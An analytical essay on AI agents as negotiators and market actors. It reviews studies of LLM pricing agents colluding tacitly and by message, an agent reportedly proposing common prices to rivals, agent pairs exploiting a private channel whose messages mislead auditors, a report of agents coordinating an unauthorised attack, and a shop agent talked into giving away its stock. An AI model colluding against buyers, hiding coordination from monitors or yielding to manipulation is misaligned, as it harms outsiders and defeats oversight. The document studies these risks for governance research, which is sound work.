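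Project Deal assigned models at random, so richer employees were no more likely to get Opus. In an ordinary market, people who can afford a better agent will often already have more money. They could gain from each deal with someone who has a cheaper agent and use those gains to help pay for the next upgrade. In the simulated restaurants, customers with weaker models also lost more to false claims, which suggests another way for the gap to grow.

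The effect on inequality also depends on whether people can judge the quality of the agents they are buying. Shahidi and colleagues expect users to choose an agent by weighing the quality of its decisions against the effort it saves, which is difficult if they can't see that quality. Independent tests could help, as they do with other products that are hard to judge.

A marketplace could also choose rules that make bargaining skill matter less. Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions as a fair way to allocate resources. In one well-known kind, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bicycle is worth $60 to a buyer, bidding $60 is the best strategy whatever others bid, because the bid affects whether the buyer wins but not what the buyer pays. A clever agent then has little advantage over a simple one. But the agent still has to know that the bicycle is worth $60 to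 its principal, and the agents in Project Swap often lacked that kind of knowledge.

AI companies could also limit how their agents treat weaker opponents. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. Any such limit creates a conflict for the agent, because holding back may get its principal a worse price.

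### Companies and their suppliers

Some large companies already use agents in negotiations with far more at stake. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to handle supplier deals at scale. Its announcement does not specify whether people or agents negotiate for the suppliers, so it is not evidence of how two companies' agents deal with each other. It also gives no figures for agreed prices or later disputes.

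People dealing with an AI agent can find weaknesses that another agent might never look for. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran a shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Journalists talked it into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

Anthropic also had an agent run a shop for its employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic noted that they were "not entirely typical customers". The agent refused requests for harmful items, but it also failed to accept $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. In Project Deal, the employees never spoke to each other's agents, which may be one reason trading went smoothly.

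Suppliers' agents would pose other dangers, such as prompt injection on a scale that no human negotiator could match. To provide useful evidence, companies would therefore need to report who was on each side, how the agreements compared with those that human negotiators had reached, and whether both sides kept to the terms. Courts can usually enforce such agreements, so good compliance would not show that the agents were trustworthy.

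### Rules without an experimenter

The rule-making experiments described earlier gave agents a procedure for proposing and adopting rules. On open platforms, agents might develop rules without being asked. The largest example so far involves OpenClaw, software that individuals and organisations use to run their own agents. Many agents have accounts on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents.

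Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, summarises what researchers have measured on open platforms. Yee and Sharma studied more than 770,000 registered agents, of which 90,704, or about 12%, were active during the period they analysed. They report that agents took on different roles and began to form norms. Agents also worked on tasks together, but succeeded only 6.7% of the time. Whether cooperation helped depends on how that rate compares with the success rate of single agents on similar tasks.

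The norms that appear on such a site may come from people steering the agents rather than from agents solving problems together. Each agent has an owner who writes its instructions and can tell it what to post, and one person may run many agents. Agents can also download skills that other users have published, and the OpenClaw registry has had more than 10,700 of these. If a thousand agents follow the same rule because they installed the same skill, the rule came from whoever wrote the skill. Some posts may not come from the agents at all. Ruan reports that a data breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million of the tokens that agents use to identify themselves. Someone who obtained a token might be able to post as its agent.

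Agents may also be imitating text from their training. Language models have learned from huge amounts of online discussion, in which people greet newcomers, argue about rules and scold those who break them. An agent on a similar site may produce the same kinds of posts without any need for a rule. In Project Deal, one agent arranging the day out with the dog apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a person on the internet.

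A third possibility is that conventions on Moltbook spread because agents copy each other, as they did in the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues.

Researchers could test these explanations by setting up several identical sites, with the same models and no intervention by owners, and giving each a different starting history. If the same rule appeared on every site, it would probably come from training. If the rules depended on early events at each site, copying or some other interaction between agents would be a more likely source. A record of owners' instructions on the real site would show how often a new norm followed a human request. The strongest sign of a useful institution would be agents that follow a rule even when they would benefit from breaking it, and that give something up to enforce it.

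### What the platforms lack

Ruan also used a checklist to examine whether the OpenClaw ecosystem has the institutions that a lasting society needs. Its 64 yes-or-no items are derived from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons and cover functions such as setting collective goals, settling disputes and passing on values. Publicly documented evidence supported at most 19% of the items, or about 12. Ruan found plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and no coordination between the parts that existed.

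This is one researcher's judgement based on one demanding theory, and a society probably doesn't need everything on the list. But the lack of enforcement has had practical consequences, such as an attack Ruan cites that involved 1,184 malicious skills. The evidence from Moltbook therefore shows at most some shared norms, not a working institution.

Current agents may also be poorly suited to building institutions on their own. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a clear request and result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and nobody in charge. A purchase in Project Deal was closer to the first case, since it ended once the two agents agreed. Governing a shared site means dealing with the same agents repeatedly,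 including those that object to the rules.

The companies that own the platforms may therefore write the rules. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If the bicycle's buyer and seller used agents on different platforms, each platform could punish its own agent for breaking a promise. But if the platforms disagreed about what the agents had promised, the buyer and seller would need someone with authority over both platforms.

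## Agreements between agents that harm outsiders

The experiments so far evaluated agreements by their effects on the agents that made them or the people those agents served. But an agreement can also benefit its parties while harming outsiders.

Suppose two shops sell the same bicycle lock, which costs each of them $10. Ten buyers would pay up to $20 for a lock, and ten others up to $12. If competition keeps the price at $11, all 20 buy one. The shops earn $20 between them, and the buyers gain $100 (ten gain $9 each and ten gain $1). If the shops agree to charge $19, only the first ten buy. The shops then earn $90 and the buyers gain $10. The agreement gives the shops an extra $70 but costs the buyers $90. The remaining $20 is lost because ten people who valued a lock at more than the shops' cost go without one.

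The shops face a social dilemma of their own. If they both charge $19 and share the ten sales equally, each earns $45, but a shop that cuts its price to $18 takes all ten buyers and earns $80. Keeping the price at $19 would therefore look like successful cooperation in an experiment that measured only the shops' payoffs.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term "AI collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Suppose two shops are run by AI agents. Their collusion is explicit if they message each other to agree on a price of $19. It is tacit if they exchange no messages but both keep prices high, for example because each expects the other to respond to a price cut with its own. Tacit collusion is harder to police because it leaves no record of an agreement.

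### High prices without messages

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without communicating. In each of 300 periods, two agents set prices for competing firms' products. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could keep notes for later. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, how demand worked, or that its competitor was an AI.

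If prices are scaled so that each unit costs $1 to make, a firm that charges *p* against a competitor's price of *r* sells

*q* = 100 × *u*(*p*) / (*u*(*p*) + *u*(*r*) + 1), where *u*(*x*) = exp((2 − *x*)/0.25)

A firm that undercuts its rival gains some of the rival's customers, but not all of them, because the products differ. In the single-period equilibrium, both firms charge $1.47, the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92. By the standard measure of consumer surplus for this kind of demand, raising the price from $1.47 to $1.92 costs buyers about $39 a period and earns the firms about $23 more.

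The researchers compared two prompts that differed by only a few lines. The "profitability" prompt told agents not to take actions that undermine profitability. The "undercutting" prompt reminded them that they would usually sell more by charging less than the competitor. The next table gives averages for the last 50 periods.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | $22.29 |
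| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | $1.69 | $28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability prompt | $1.79 | $27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.92 | $33.75 |

GPT-4 charged significantly more with the profitability prompt than with the undercutting one, and sometimes more than a monopolist would. The reminder about undercutting gave agents no new information, since agents with the profitability prompt answered yes all 20 times when the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more. A shopkeeper could therefore raise prices for customers by giving an agent a prompt that looks harmless.

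Avoiding a price war seems to be part of the reason. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

Evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. With the profitability prompt, an agent charged about 1 cent less after its competitor had charged 10 cents less. At that rate, an agent that permanently undercut the monopoly price by 20 cents would lead its competitor to cut by only about 4 cents and earn roughly 15% more than before. A sudden large cut might provoke a stronger response than this average suggests. When the researchers paired an agent given the undercutting prompt with one given the profitability prompt, the undercutting agent charged less and earned more. Some of the high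 prices may therefore reflect excessive caution, which a more aggressive competitor could exploit.

How much LLM agents raise prices also depends on the number of sellers, the type of competitor and the choice of model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient LLM agents charged 36% more than the competitive benchmark when there were three sellers, 11% more with four and 3% more with five. Collusion broke down completely when an LLM agent faced a program that used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), two copies of Llama-3.3-70B charged less than human participants did.

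Companies may select for high prices without meaning to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic procedure repeatedly revised agents' prompts to increase profit. The agents' collusion became more stable, and they continued to collude in markets that were new to them.

### What messages add

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran ten sessions in which sellers could message each other and ten in which they could not. Five sellers each valued one lot of metal at $80, and five buyers each valued one at $100. In each of 30 rounds, sellers named asking prices and buyers named bids, then software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. All the agents in this comparison ran on GPT-4.1.

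Sellers that could send messages also faced two kinds of pressure. In some sessions, a second model read the messages, and the sellers were told in their instructions that they could lose their licence for colluding. In others, they received a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that failed to keep their profit margins healthy.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
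|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

When they could send messages, sellers planned together more often and asked for higher and more similar prices. But they earned less, probably because buyers refused more of their offers. If the profit figures cover all five sellers, the averages imply roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 80 without. Each missed trade wastes $20 of surplus, so the sellers' coordination may have hurt both sides. However, the margins of error are wide and overlap for both price and profit. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, although any price between $80 and $100 would clear a market with equal numbers of such buyers and sellers.

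Monitoring lowered prices when sellers were under no other pressure, but made almost no difference when the chief executive demanded higher margins. A company that monitors its agents' messages could therefore lose the benefit by setting profit targets.

In other experiments, agents have openly proposed cartels. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents used their first messages to agree on a price of 15. In another run, they only announced price increases and talked about staying competitive, but still reached 15 by the tenth turn. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked".

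Agents can talk about working together without forming a cartel. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), pairs of traders could exchange short messages while buying and selling an asset. Another model classified 300 messages from agents running on Qwen3-8B and found talk of acting together in 71%. But only 25% included a proposal to trade less, as a cartel would, and most of those were sent when trading little was already the best choice. None included a threat against a partner that traded more than agreed.

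### A private channel inside a team

Agents meant to work for the same organisation can also form a group that serves its own interests. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on shared tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. In some runs, two of the agents also had a private channel.

The researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much it could have improved its own result by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. A separate model read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

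With ordinary instructions, the private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence of collusion, because if the channel had no effect, at least 11 models would still show an increase about one time in three. When the pair was instructed to maximise its own joint reward, 15 models showed an increase, which would rarely happen by chance. The design also doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more opportunity to talk. In one published message from a pair with ordinary instructions, an agent suggests dividing the tasks to avoid duplicating work.

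The messages were a poor guide to the pair's actions. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often do not carry out the plan. Models with higher collusion scores did not tend to gain a larger advantage. An auditor who reads only the messages could therefore accuse harmless agents and miss harmful ones. Outside such simulations, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had coordinated by message in an unauthorised attack.

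### Penalties for dividing a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforceable rules could prevent tacit collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. The design comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which two firms sold the same two products. Without exchanging messages, the firms divided the market so that each mostly made one product.

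The new experiment had three versions. In the first, the agents pursued profit. In the second, their prompts also contained rules against collusion and market division. The third used a "governance graph", a public document that lists each status a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended), what triggers each change of status, and how a firm can return to good standing.

Software checks each round for signs such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing their quantities together. It can apply only the penalties in the document, and it records every decision. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 100%, with a minimum of $200. Each firm also receives a notice about its status and how to improve it. In theory, the penalties deter collusion if

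*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from colluding

where *p* is the chance of detection and *S* is the expected loss from the penalty. If colluding earns $300 and the software catches half the cases, the expected penalty has to be at least $600.

The researchers ran each version 90 times with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against themselves and against each other. They rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

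| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The governance graph reduced the average rating for all six combinations of models. Written rules alone had little effect, and GPT-5 Mini's rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under them. But the governance graph worked partly by correcting firms after they broke the rules, since 81 of its 90 runs involved at least one warning or other penalty. The software imposed 427 fines in total.

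The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because only firms under the governance graph received regular feedback. Sending the same notices without fines would show how much the information contributed. The rating also uses the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the software monitors, so firms could improve the rating just by meeting the software's criteria.

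A lower rating may not mean buyers were better off, either. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with its competitor's costs reversed, and each product's price is $100 minus half the total quantity. At the competitive benchmark, a firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about $63. In the original study, firms often settled on about 80 units of one and 5 of the other. That counts as severe collusion on the rating scale, but each product would sell for only $57.50.

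The profits raise the same doubt. Without rules, the firms earned a combined average of $79,829 per run, equal to their profit from 27.6 rounds at the benchmark. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less per round than at the benchmark. The runs probably were that long, since the prompts could show 30 rounds of history and the original study ran for 50. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system of notices and fines can change how agents divide a market, but not that it protects buyers.

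### Helping cooperation without helping cartels

Tools that help agents cooperate could also help them form a cartel. In the lock example, the shops could sign a contract under which a shop that charges less than $19 pays the other $36. A shop that undercut the other would then earn $44 instead of $80, which is less than the $45 it would earn by keeping the agreement. This is the same kind of payment that made contracting successful in CoopEval. A court would normally refuse to enforce a price-fixing agreement, but software would collect the payment unless somebody had designed it not to.

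Removing the ability to collude might also remove useful cooperation. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that learning programs end up at competitive prices if they consistently avoid any action that, in their experience, is worse than another action no matter what the competitor does. But cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is such an action, so avoiding these actions would also prevent cooperation that harms nobody. The paper leaves open how to design agents that cooperate only when it is beneficial.

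Another approach is to judge agreements by their effects on outsiders. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion by the harm agents do to each other or to third parties, whether or not the agents consider themselves better off. The platform's operator decides what counts as harm. This approach requires someone to identify the outsiders and measure their losses. In a market, the operator may also be a poor judge if it earns a commission on every sale, since it then gains from higher prices.

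*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes requiring certification for AI agents before they make market decisions. But since a few lines of a prompt can change prices substantially, a certificate for a model might not cover the agent that a company builds from it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests adapting methods already used against human cartels, such as audits, sanctions and leniency for members who report the others. The paper classifies these methods but does not test whether they work on AI agents.

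Tewolde accepts that evaluations should ask who benefits from cooperation and who bears the costs. He proposes "mechanism cards" that would describe what each cooperation tool requires, how well it works and what safety failures researchers have seen. He writes that work is still under way on whether such tools can support beneficial cooperation without also helping harmful collusion.

A direct test would give agents the same tool in two settings, such as a fishery where restraint preserves the stock and a market where restraint raises prices for buyers. The tool would have to support cooperation in the fishery and prevent it in the market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested only a market, so their results don't show whether the governance graph would also penalise agents for cooperating to preserve fish stocks.
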